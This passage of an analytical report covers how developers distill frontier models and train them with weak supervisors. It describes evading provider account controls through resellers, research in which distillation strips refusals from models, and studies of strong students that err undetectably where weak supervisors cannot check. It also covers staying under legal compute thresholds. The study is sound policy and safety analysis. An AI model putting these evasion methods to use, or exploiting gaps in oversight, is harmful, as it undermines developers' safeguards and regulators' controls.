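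The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call it a legitimate technique. The agencies object to how the companies got access, and the ministry's statement does not mention the fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating at private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

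The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

SCSP tracks the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. China's best model was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points, in a year when, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies took up distillation. If distillation were the main reason the gap had narrowed, one might have expected the narrowing to continue. But the gap might have grown even more without distillation, and SCSP says that benchmark scores cannot separate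 copied progress from Chinese developers' own.

A proper test would train the same base model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do. For now, the view that distillation is one factor among several has more support. R1-Zero's improvement came from reinforcement learning, and a company still has to pre-train a good base model before copied answers help much. Distillation probably matters most in the areas the prompts targeted, such as coding and tool use, where automatic tests and realistic practice tasks are expensive to build.

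### Defenses

The simplest defense is to know who the customers are. *DeepSeek may have used Google's Gemini to train its latest model* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI began to require a government-issued ID from organizations that wanted access to some of its advanced models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. Chinese companies get around such checks by buying access from resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

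Single accounts may not look suspicious. Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign to the 45 days from April 22 to June 5, 2026. The average account therefore made about 26 requests a day:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26

A programmer using an AI agent can easily make that many requests. Detection therefore depends on patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on one prompt. Because distillers spread their requests over several companies and cloud platforms, the NSA, CISA and FBI want those companies to share what they find.

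The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the provider would not tell the user. A silent change is harder to work around than a ban, because a banned distiller knows to open a new account. But a filter could also mistake honest customers for distillers, and they could then receive worse answers without knowing why.

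How well altered answers would work depends on the subject. A distiller can run code or check a mathematical result. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already have systems for judging the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. Mistakes that get through may do limited damage, since Yuan and colleagues' student gained ten points from solutions that were all wrong. Altered answers should do more harm where checking is slow, as in laboratory biology. They could also work if they removed the useful reasoning instead of adding errors.

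None of this stops a company from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to prevent than direct campaigns. Gudibande and colleagues assembled their main data set from other people's conversations already on the internet, without sending ChatGPT any requests for it. But bought conversations cover only what the original users asked, so they are less suitable for building one chosen skill.

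Defenses can still slow a follower down by raising the price of good data and reducing the supply. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Their effects would be hard to separate, because distillation partly substitutes for chips. Nathan Lambert, discussing whether DeepSeek had trained on Google's Gemini, said that buying synthetic data would be "literally effectively more compute" for a company with plenty of money and few GPUs.

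### Distillation and weak supervision compared

Account checks and altered answers work only against distillation, since nobody can cut off a weak supervisor that runs on the user's own machine. But distillation has produced stronger results than weak supervision. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed V3 at competition mathematics, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scores 158 on the Epoch index, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5, from which it was allegedly distilled. Moonshot also had to pre-train a very large model first, so distillation does not explain all of Kimi K3's performance.

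No comparable result exists for weak supervision, and nobody has shown that it can reach frontier quality. Followers have caught up on some measures, but they had other means of doing so, including better teachers. Their progress is therefore poor evidence that weak supervisors can recover what costly post-training gives.

A distilled student usually falls short of its teacher and cannot learn what the teacher has not learned, whereas a student with a weak supervisor is limited mainly by its own base model. This difference would matter if the leading companies slowed down to work on safety. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is how the gap would change during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and single out distillation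 in the second part because it is plausibly important and relatively easy to fix. During a pause, distillers could finish copying the existing models but would then have no new ones to copy, while developers using weak supervision could keep improving their models until they reached the limits of their base models.

Open-weight models weaken this contrast. A follower can distill Kimi K3 on its own hardware, where no provider can cut off its access and it can read the probability of every token. Access controls on closed models protect only what those models can do beyond the best open-weight ones. When an open-weight developer distills a closed model and publishes the result, as the agencies say Moonshot did, the copied ability becomes available to everyone.

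### Using both

A developer can use distillation to make the weak supervisor. In their main experiment, for example, Feng and colleagues derived the policy shift from a small model that began as a distilled copy of R1, an open model. They did not use R1 when they transferred the shift to larger students.

The same sequence could start from a closed model. Suppose a company collects 100,000 coding solutions from a frontier model before it loses access. It trains a small model on them, improves that model against automatic tests, and then uses the versions from before and after that improvement to train a much larger base model. The supervisor is weaker than its student, as in any weak-to-strong training, but part of its ability came from a model stronger than either. Experiments of this kind may therefore exaggerate what a developer could do without ever having had a strong teacher. Closing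 the company's account now would cut off its access to future models but would not affect the solutions it collected or the models it trained on them.

Distillation can also give the student some of the initial ability that weak supervision and reinforcement learning both depend on. In Qu's string puzzles, 100 worked examples were enough for reinforcement learning to start helping a model that had never succeeded. These were toy puzzles, and harder skills such as writing software would probably need many more examples. But if a few hundred well-chosen answers were enough for some skills, a follower could collect them through a handful of ordinary accounts, and systems that look for millions of requests would be unlikely to detect them.

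## Whether safety training carries over

When a follower copies a leading model's abilities, it does not get the filters, monitoring and account controls, which run on the leading company's servers. Safety training could still carry over, because it shapes the answers that the follower trains on. How much carries over depends on whether a student inherits its teacher's refusals, whether training for ability damages refusals the student already had, and whether a weak supervisor can teach safety on purpose. Researchers usually test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and having another model judge the answers. Most of the students they have tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

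### Inheriting a teacher's refusals

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers for about $12. Because the questions were harmless, the training answers contained no refusals. They then gave Meditron, the trained Llama and an untuned copy of Llama 50 harmful requests, such as how to fake a heart attack. A classifier marked 33 of Meditron's answers as unsafe, 23 of the untuned Llama's and 43 of the trained Llama's.

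Fifty requests is a small sample, and a teacher that gives unsafe answers to two-thirds of them has little safe behavior to pass on. The count of the teacher's unsafe answers is also doubtful, because the paper reports that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of the requests (7 of 50). If so, the classifier marked at least 26 refusals as unsafe.

In a larger test with 5,000 harmful prompts, the teacher responded unsafely 49 percent of the time, the untuned Llama 48 percent and the student 65 percent. The prompts were machine-written paraphrases, about 100 for each original request, so they count as far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. Still, the student was clearly less safe than the model it started from.

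The results don't clearly show that the student copied Meditron's skill but not its safety. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to ordinary medical questions were less like Meditron's (0.42) than the untuned Llama's were (0.50), though by another measure they were slightly closer. The student may simply have learned to answer whatever it is asked, since it gave substantive answers to 94 percent of the harmful requests, up from 78 percent before training.

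A student model should be more likely to learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data includes refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three students had already had safety training. The table gives the percentage of 3,150 other harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer. For o1-mini, it was 3.1%.

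| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on replies from o1-mini, a safer model, made the students less safe, although the change for Llama was small enough to be chance. About a third of o1-mini's replies safely discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial piece of history, instead of simply refusing. When the researchers removed these replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma still became less safe, but by a smaller amount. A student can apparently copy a flat refusal more easily than the judgment behind a careful partial answer.

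All three students also lost 4.6 to 7.8 points on a test of grade-school mathematics, and removing the careful replies did not fix that. Larger students (12 to 14 billion parameters) also became 0.9 to 8.4 points less safe after training on the full set.

A company that distills a rival's model for its coding ability has no reason to send that model harmful prompts. If the company did receive refusals, it would probably throw them out as bad answers.

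Refusals can also pass from teacher to student through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. When the training compared the two models one token at a time, the student began refusing more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, like its teacher. When it compared whole answers, the student ended up refusing nearly all the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5 percent of them.

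The cause is that refusals are short and much alike, so the two models soon agree on how to finish one. Helpful answers can continue in many ways, which leaves more room for disagreement. Strauss and colleagues prove that training on whole answers pulls each token toward an altered version of the teacher:

altered teacher(token) ∝ teacher(token) × e^(−later disagreement)

Here "later disagreement" is the KL divergence between the two models' continuations after that token. As an invented example, suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 20 percent of the time and with a helpful phrase 80 percent of the time. Let the later disagreement be 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after a helpful opening. The weights are then

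refusal: 0.2 × e^(−0.5) = 0.121

help: 0.8 × e^(−5) = 0.005

so training pulls the student toward refusing 96 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues' policy-shift method scores each token without regard to what follows, so it should avoid this particular failure.

### Losing refusals to harmless training

Most people who fine-tune a finished model are not thinking about refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested what such fine-tuning does to a model's existing safety training. They distilled three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller, safety-trained student models from the same families, using a standard set of 15,000 harmless instructions. They trained students on text with the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and on the same text without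 them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from two benchmarks that the students complied with.

| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Without markers | With markers | HarmBench: before | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

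Training with the markers did more damage in every case. The researchers suspect that a model's refusals are tied to the chat format, so training on thousands of harmless exchanges in that format weakens the tie. Measurements inside the models support this. In Gemma, one direction in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Training without markers left this direction almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical), but training with them lowered the similarity to 0.53.

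The students also learned more with the markers, so developers would lose performance by leaving them out. Gemma's score for following instructions, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the markers but only to 23.6 without them. With markers in half of the examples, the score still reached 29.6, but Gemma complied with 39 percent of SORRY-Bench requests.

The figures from Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the combination of markers in the student's and the teacher's text matters more than the format on the student's side, which they mainly blame. Gemma complied with 18.3 percent of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student's text had the markers, 16.9 percent when only the teacher's did, and 51.4 percent when both did. The damage also occurred without a teacher. Gemma complied with 53.2 percent of requests after training on the data set's own reference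 answers with markers.

There is therefore little reason to expect training by a weak supervisor to preserve a student's refusals, and the one direct comparison supports this. Geng and colleagues' student did worse on six safety tests after training on answers from two small models, but most of that loss also appeared when the student was trained on the Allen Institute's conventional preference data instead.

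### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless data can do more damage if it comes from a model with poor safety. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained on a modified model's output can take on that model's traits even when the data is unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of these traits the student takes on.

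They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, to five different degrees. They collected each weakened model's answers to the same harmless prompts, at most 1,000 of them, and trained students from the same family on those answers. A control student learned from the normal teacher's answers. The researchers then tested everything on 100 harmful requests and calculated what share of the teacher's damage had reached the student:

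transfer ratio = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) / (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − normal teacher's unsafe rate)

For the most heavily weakened Qwen teacher, this was

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. The Llama results looked more like a threshold effect. A teacher that gave unsafe answers 45 percent of the time produced a student that did so only 5 percent of the time, but a teacher that did so 94 percent of the time produced a student with a rate of 25 percent. The two control students gave unsafe answers only 2 and 6 percent of the time, so ordinary training on harmless answers does not explain the effect. König and colleagues did not check whether an unrelated change to the teacher would have a similar effect, and a sample of 100 requests leaves wide margins of error.

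Filtering the training data for harmful content would not have caught any of this. However, the earlier work suggests that subliminal learning may fail between models with different origins. If so, a laboratory that distills Claude into its own model would be unlikely to transfer Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, this way. The risk is greater when a small model supervises a larger one from the same developer, as in many of the policy-shift experiments. König and colleagues used teachers and students of the same size, so they did not test whether traits pass between models of different sizes. They also measured only the loss of refusals, so their results do not show that a very safe teacher would make its students safer.

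### Teaching safety on purpose

A follower who wants a safe model can try to teach safety directly, for example through deliberative alignment. In this method, a teacher that is a reasoning model receives a written safety policy and a harmful prompt, and thinks through what the policy requires before it answers. A student model then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy, so that it learns to work out the rules for itself. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and six students, from 0.5 to 14 billion. In some pairings the teacher was weaker than the student, and others were ordinary distillation.

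Larger teachers gave safer answers, but they did not reliably produce safer students, and some small teachers produced safer students than large ones did. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach safety with a weak supervisor. However, when the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher supervised the 14-billion-parameter student, the student lost between 48 and 57 percent of its general usefulness, as measured on grade-school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge. The teacher was much worse at reasoning in general, and the student picked up that weakness along with the safety reasoning it imitated. Geng and colleagues saw a smaller loss when their student imitated weaker models' answers.

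The training did not fully replace the students' original behavior either. Pathmanathan and Huang had the students answer each harmful request eight times. For many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers tended to be those closest, in probabilities and internal activations, to what the student would have produced before safety training. Choosing the answer whose activations differed most from those of the original model reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered the students' usefulness by about 8 percent in mathematics and 11 percent on the knowledge test, and it requires generating eight answers for every one the user sees.

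In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of a weak teacher by using the student model as its own teacher. They adjust the internal activations of a copy of the model until it refuses almost every request, including harmless ones. They then compare the copy's probabilities with the original's to find the 50 tokens whose probabilities the adjustment raises most consistently, such as those for "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The original model writes answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens toward the copy's. Because the training does not directly target any other token, the model keeps most of its other abilities.

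| Model | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The unsafe rates are averages over seven benchmarks, and the ability scores are averages over five. The improvement is large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama ones. Restricting the training to 50 tokens seems to protect ability. When the researchers applied the same training to the whole vocabulary, Llama 3.2 3B's average in mathematics and programming was 41.1 instead of 44.9. Another method they tested cut the same model's general ability score from 63.6 to 34.0.

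SafeSteer shows that safety training can work with very little data, but its teacher is a modified copy of the student, so it is not weak supervision. It also works only on a model that can already refuse requests. A follower who starts from a base model would first have to teach refusals some other way. For a follower who starts from a finished open-weight model, 100 prompts may be enough to restore some of the safety behavior that later training weakened. Nobody in these studies tried that on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

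### Where the weak supervisor cannot check

A supervisor can only correct what it understands. If a strong student learns to behave well on the requests its supervisor can judge and badly on the rest, it will seem safer than it is. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this behavior in a setting that resembles real post-training, where developers want a model to be both harmless and helpful and the two goals sometimes conflict.

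Yang and colleagues trained a weak supervisor on 4,000 human judgments of which of two replies was less harmful, then used it to label 4,000 more pairs. They trained one copy of the strong student on those labels alone and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for favoring harmful replies or a set of examples about helpfulness. The conflict made the second copy get some pairs wrong that the first got right. The "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes made on pairs that the strong model could judge correctly and the weak one could not. A model counted as able to judge a pair if, after training on human judgments, it was more than 75 percent confident in the right answer.

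Such mistakes appeared in almost every experiment, and their share grew with the difference in ability between the two models. Using a medium-sized model as a go-between helped only somewhat. Part of the growth may be arithmetic, because the more a student knows that its supervisor does not, the larger the share of its mistakes that will fall within that knowledge, even if they are scattered at random. The score measures where the errors are, not whether the student intends to deceive.

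Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) left out the conflicting goal in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They trained Llama models on two datasets of harmlessness judgments and measured the percentage of the student's errors that it made confidently while its supervisor was unsure. The table shows these percentages.

| Data | How the weak supervisor trained | Student trained by fine-tuning | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
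|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 45.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3 | 16.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.3 |

In all four rows, reinforcement learning left more of these errors than fine-tuning did. The size of the difference varies too much to predict what it would be elsewhere, and Osooli and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They suggest monitoring how widely the student's confidence varies, since this tracked the errors closely. But some of that relationship follows from how these errors are defined, because a model whose confidence stays near 50 percent cannot be confidently wrong.

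These results matter most for requests that take expertise to recognize as dangerous, such as those for some laboratory protocols. A small model may teach a large one to refuse obvious requests for a weapon but not these less obvious ones, and a test with only obvious requests would not reveal that failure.

### Why the recipes are neutral

None of the methods for training on a weak model's signal contains anything that distinguishes a good change from a bad one. The policy shift is the clearest case. It multiplies the student's probability for each answer by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before its own training. Suppose, as an invented example, that safety training raised a small model's chance of refusing a certain harmful request from 30 to 90 percent, and that a large student now refuses it 20 percent of the time. With the penalty α set to 1, the student's new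 weights are

refuse: 0.20 × (0.90 / 0.30) = 0.60

comply: 0.80 × (0.10 / 0.70) = 0.11

and it refuses 0.60 / 0.71, or about 84 percent of the time. If the small model had instead trained on mathematics and its refusals had not changed, both ratios would be 1 and the student would still refuse 20 percent of the time. In this ideal case the method neither adds safety nor removes it, though in practice training on mathematics may change a small model's refusals too.

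Labels and written solutions also pass on the supervisor's standards along with its answers. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious weak supervisor could in theory use these techniques to amplify undesirable behavior.

Researchers who develop such methods have studied ability much more than safety. Feng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, for example, tested their students on subjects such as mathematics, not on refusals. Yao and colleagues did train students to recognize the more helpful or harmless of two replies, but this doesn't show whether the students would give harmless replies themselves. Jeon and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to compare a few answers for harmlessness. On a question about a lethal poison, it judged only two models' answers safer than the one the data set preferred. One model had trained with RAVEN, their method for combining several weak supervisors, and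 the other on correct labels. A few examples can't establish a rate, so Geng and colleagues' six safety tests remain the best measurement of how a weak training signal affects a chatbot's refusals.

The evidence therefore favors premise 4, with one qualification. Safety rarely carries over unless a developer aims for it, but a developer who wants it can add some cheaply, at least to a small model that already refuses harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, which suggests that not all developers make safety a priority. Further training can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer who publishes a model with safeguards cannot ensure that other people's copies keep them.

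## What compute thresholds in law catch and miss

Developers do not always add safeguards voluntarily, and several governments now require developers of the most powerful models to manage the risks. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all identify such models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Cheap post-training adds so few operations that someone who applies it to another company's model will almost never cross a threshold. How much this matters depends on whether the law already covers the company that trained the base model.

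### Why lawmakers count operations

A law on dangerous AI needs a test that developers can apply to themselves, preferably before they know what a new model can do. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it is not feasible to list every capability that would make a model "general-purpose". Training compute is easier to work with because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number. A common rule of thumb for language models is

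training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Models with higher compute totals have generally been more capable, but the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" and that it may change its approach. The total measures only how much work the chips did, so a better training method can make a model more capable without raising it.

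### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company legally responsible for the model, called the provider, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act but not these rules, the National Law Review reports.

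Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even a modifier who crosses the limit has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

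California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

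New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Who has the heavier duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
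| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Plans and audits due from January 2028 |

Only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 FLOP so far. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

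### The distillation clause that New York removed

New York came close to regulating distillation directly. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of computing.

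The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed that clause when it repealed and replaced the whole article. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), do not mention distillation. Some summaries written before the amendment passed, including one in the National Law Review, still list distilled models among those the law covers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly describes the final version as following California's definition.

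The clause would have had less effect than it seems to, because the duties in the 2025 version fell only on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because it was not a large developer. The clause would mainly have stopped a large company from escaping its duties by releasing a smaller, distilled version of its own model.

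The bill would also have missed weak supervision. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, but a weak supervisor is usually smaller than its student. The definition covered only "supervised" techniques, which might exclude methods that use a teacher's scores as a reward for reinforcement learning.

### How far below the lines cheap post-training falls

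Feng and colleagues needed 32 GPU-hours on A100 chips to transfer a small model's policy shift to a larger student. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run used at most

32 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP

This compute is nearly 300,000 times below the EU's threshold and nearly 3 million times below the American one. Even with the small model's own reinforcement learning included, the combined 5,152 GPU-hours come to at most 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP if that training also ran on A100s. That is still about 1,700 times below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

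Even training a much larger student would fall well short of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The rough estimate of $25,000 for training Kimi K3 on the difference between two small models assumes about 2,300 hours on B200 chips. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, that is at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The higher estimate of $1.25 million, which allows for longer solutions and repeated attempts, corresponds to about 9 × 10^23. The conventional recipe, at about $4.3 million, has a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^24. Its actual total would be lower, because chips rarely reach their peak, but a company using it would have to calculate that total to know whether it had crossed the line. The estimates for the cheap method are low enough to make that calculation unnecessary.

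Training on copied answers takes little computation as well. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February averaged 1,000 tokens, training a model the size of Kimi K3 on all of them once would take

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9) ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

or a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

### Three cases

| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
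| A start-up post-trains someone else's open-weight model | No duties as a model provider, unless it uses more than a third of the original compute | Almost certainly no duties, unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself |
| A follower distills a frontier model into a new model | Presumption of systemic risk if the new model's total exceeds 10^25 | Duties if the new model's total exceeds 10^26, not counting the teacher's training |
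| A frontier laboratory post-trains its own model | Existing duties continue | Existing duties continue, with a new report if the change is substantial |

The first case depends on the distinction between a frontier model and a frontier developer. Suppose an open-weight model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a start-up trains it further with 10^22 FLOP. The result is still a frontier model under state law, because the count includes the original run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, and the start-up used about a ten-thousandth of that. On the natural reading, the start-up has no duties for the frontier model it produced.

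The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer a little differently, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Since those specifications include the original run, the state could argue that a company modifying a model must count that run's compute as well as its own. Even if a court agreed, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, which leaves open how the law treats a company that retrains one.

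In the second case, a follower that fine-tunes an existing open-weight model on a frontier model's answers is in the same position as the start-up. If it pre-trains a new model instead, that training counts, but the state definitions don't add the operations used to train the frontier model. The frontier model is not the "preceding foundation model", because the follower never modifies it.

The EU counts slightly more, because Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the rules, includes synthetic data generation in the total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the teacher used a trillion parameters per token, which would be very large, writing 16 billion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/300 of the threshold, so counting the teacher's answers matters far less than counting its training would.

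A frontier laboratory gains no legal advantage from using less compute to improve its own model if that model is already above the threshold. In the EU, Orrick explains, anything the original provider later does to the model is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the one-third test does not apply. Low-compute methods could help a laboratory whose model is just below a threshold. Suppose a hypothetical base model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Adding 10 percent through conventional reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model in all three states. A transfer using 10^22 FLOP could make it just as capable while keeping it outside all three laws.

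### The loophole argument and the reply

Compute thresholds are useful as long as dangerous abilities take a lot of compute to produce. If a small training run can add such an ability to an existing model, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. Developers can choose such a method partly to avoid the law, or stay below the threshold without knowing the law exists. Nobody has yet shown that weak supervision can draw out the ability to hack or to make a biological weapon, so this gap in the law is still hypothetical.

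One reply is that all these methods need a strong base model, and the law covers that model's developer if training it took enough computation. The elicitation theory strengthens this reply because it implies that the developer can discover the model's dangerous abilities by trying the same cheap methods before release. Regulating thousands of people who might fine-tune the model would then be unnecessary as well as impractical.

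State law gives this reply some support. California defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A large developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider what other people will do with them, but the law does not specify any tests. New York's 2025 version required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could "be modified" or used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that requirement, the distillation clause, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

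The reply is convincing for closed models. When OpenAI or Anthropic post-trains its own model, the company answers to the regulator, controls the weights and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

### Where the reply fails

Publishing a model's weights separates the developer's duties from what later happens to the model. A covered developer can assess the risks, publish its report and comply with every rule, and a month later someone else can improve the model without the developer knowing. The modified version is in practice a different model, but nobody has to publish a report on it. California's categories of critical safety incident include the "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. That category does not seem to apply when a license lets anyone modify the weights, although the developer would still have to report a catastrophe to which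 its release had materially contributed.

For developers in other countries, enforcement is a bigger problem than scope. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, according to Crowell & Moring. But New York can seek at most $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the 2025 version, and only from a large frontier developer. A Chinese company with no business in New York could ignore the demand. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, which is a more serious threat to a company that wants European customers. Neither a penalty nor a market restriction removes copies that people have already downloaded, or affects someone abroad who modifies a model and never publishes the result.

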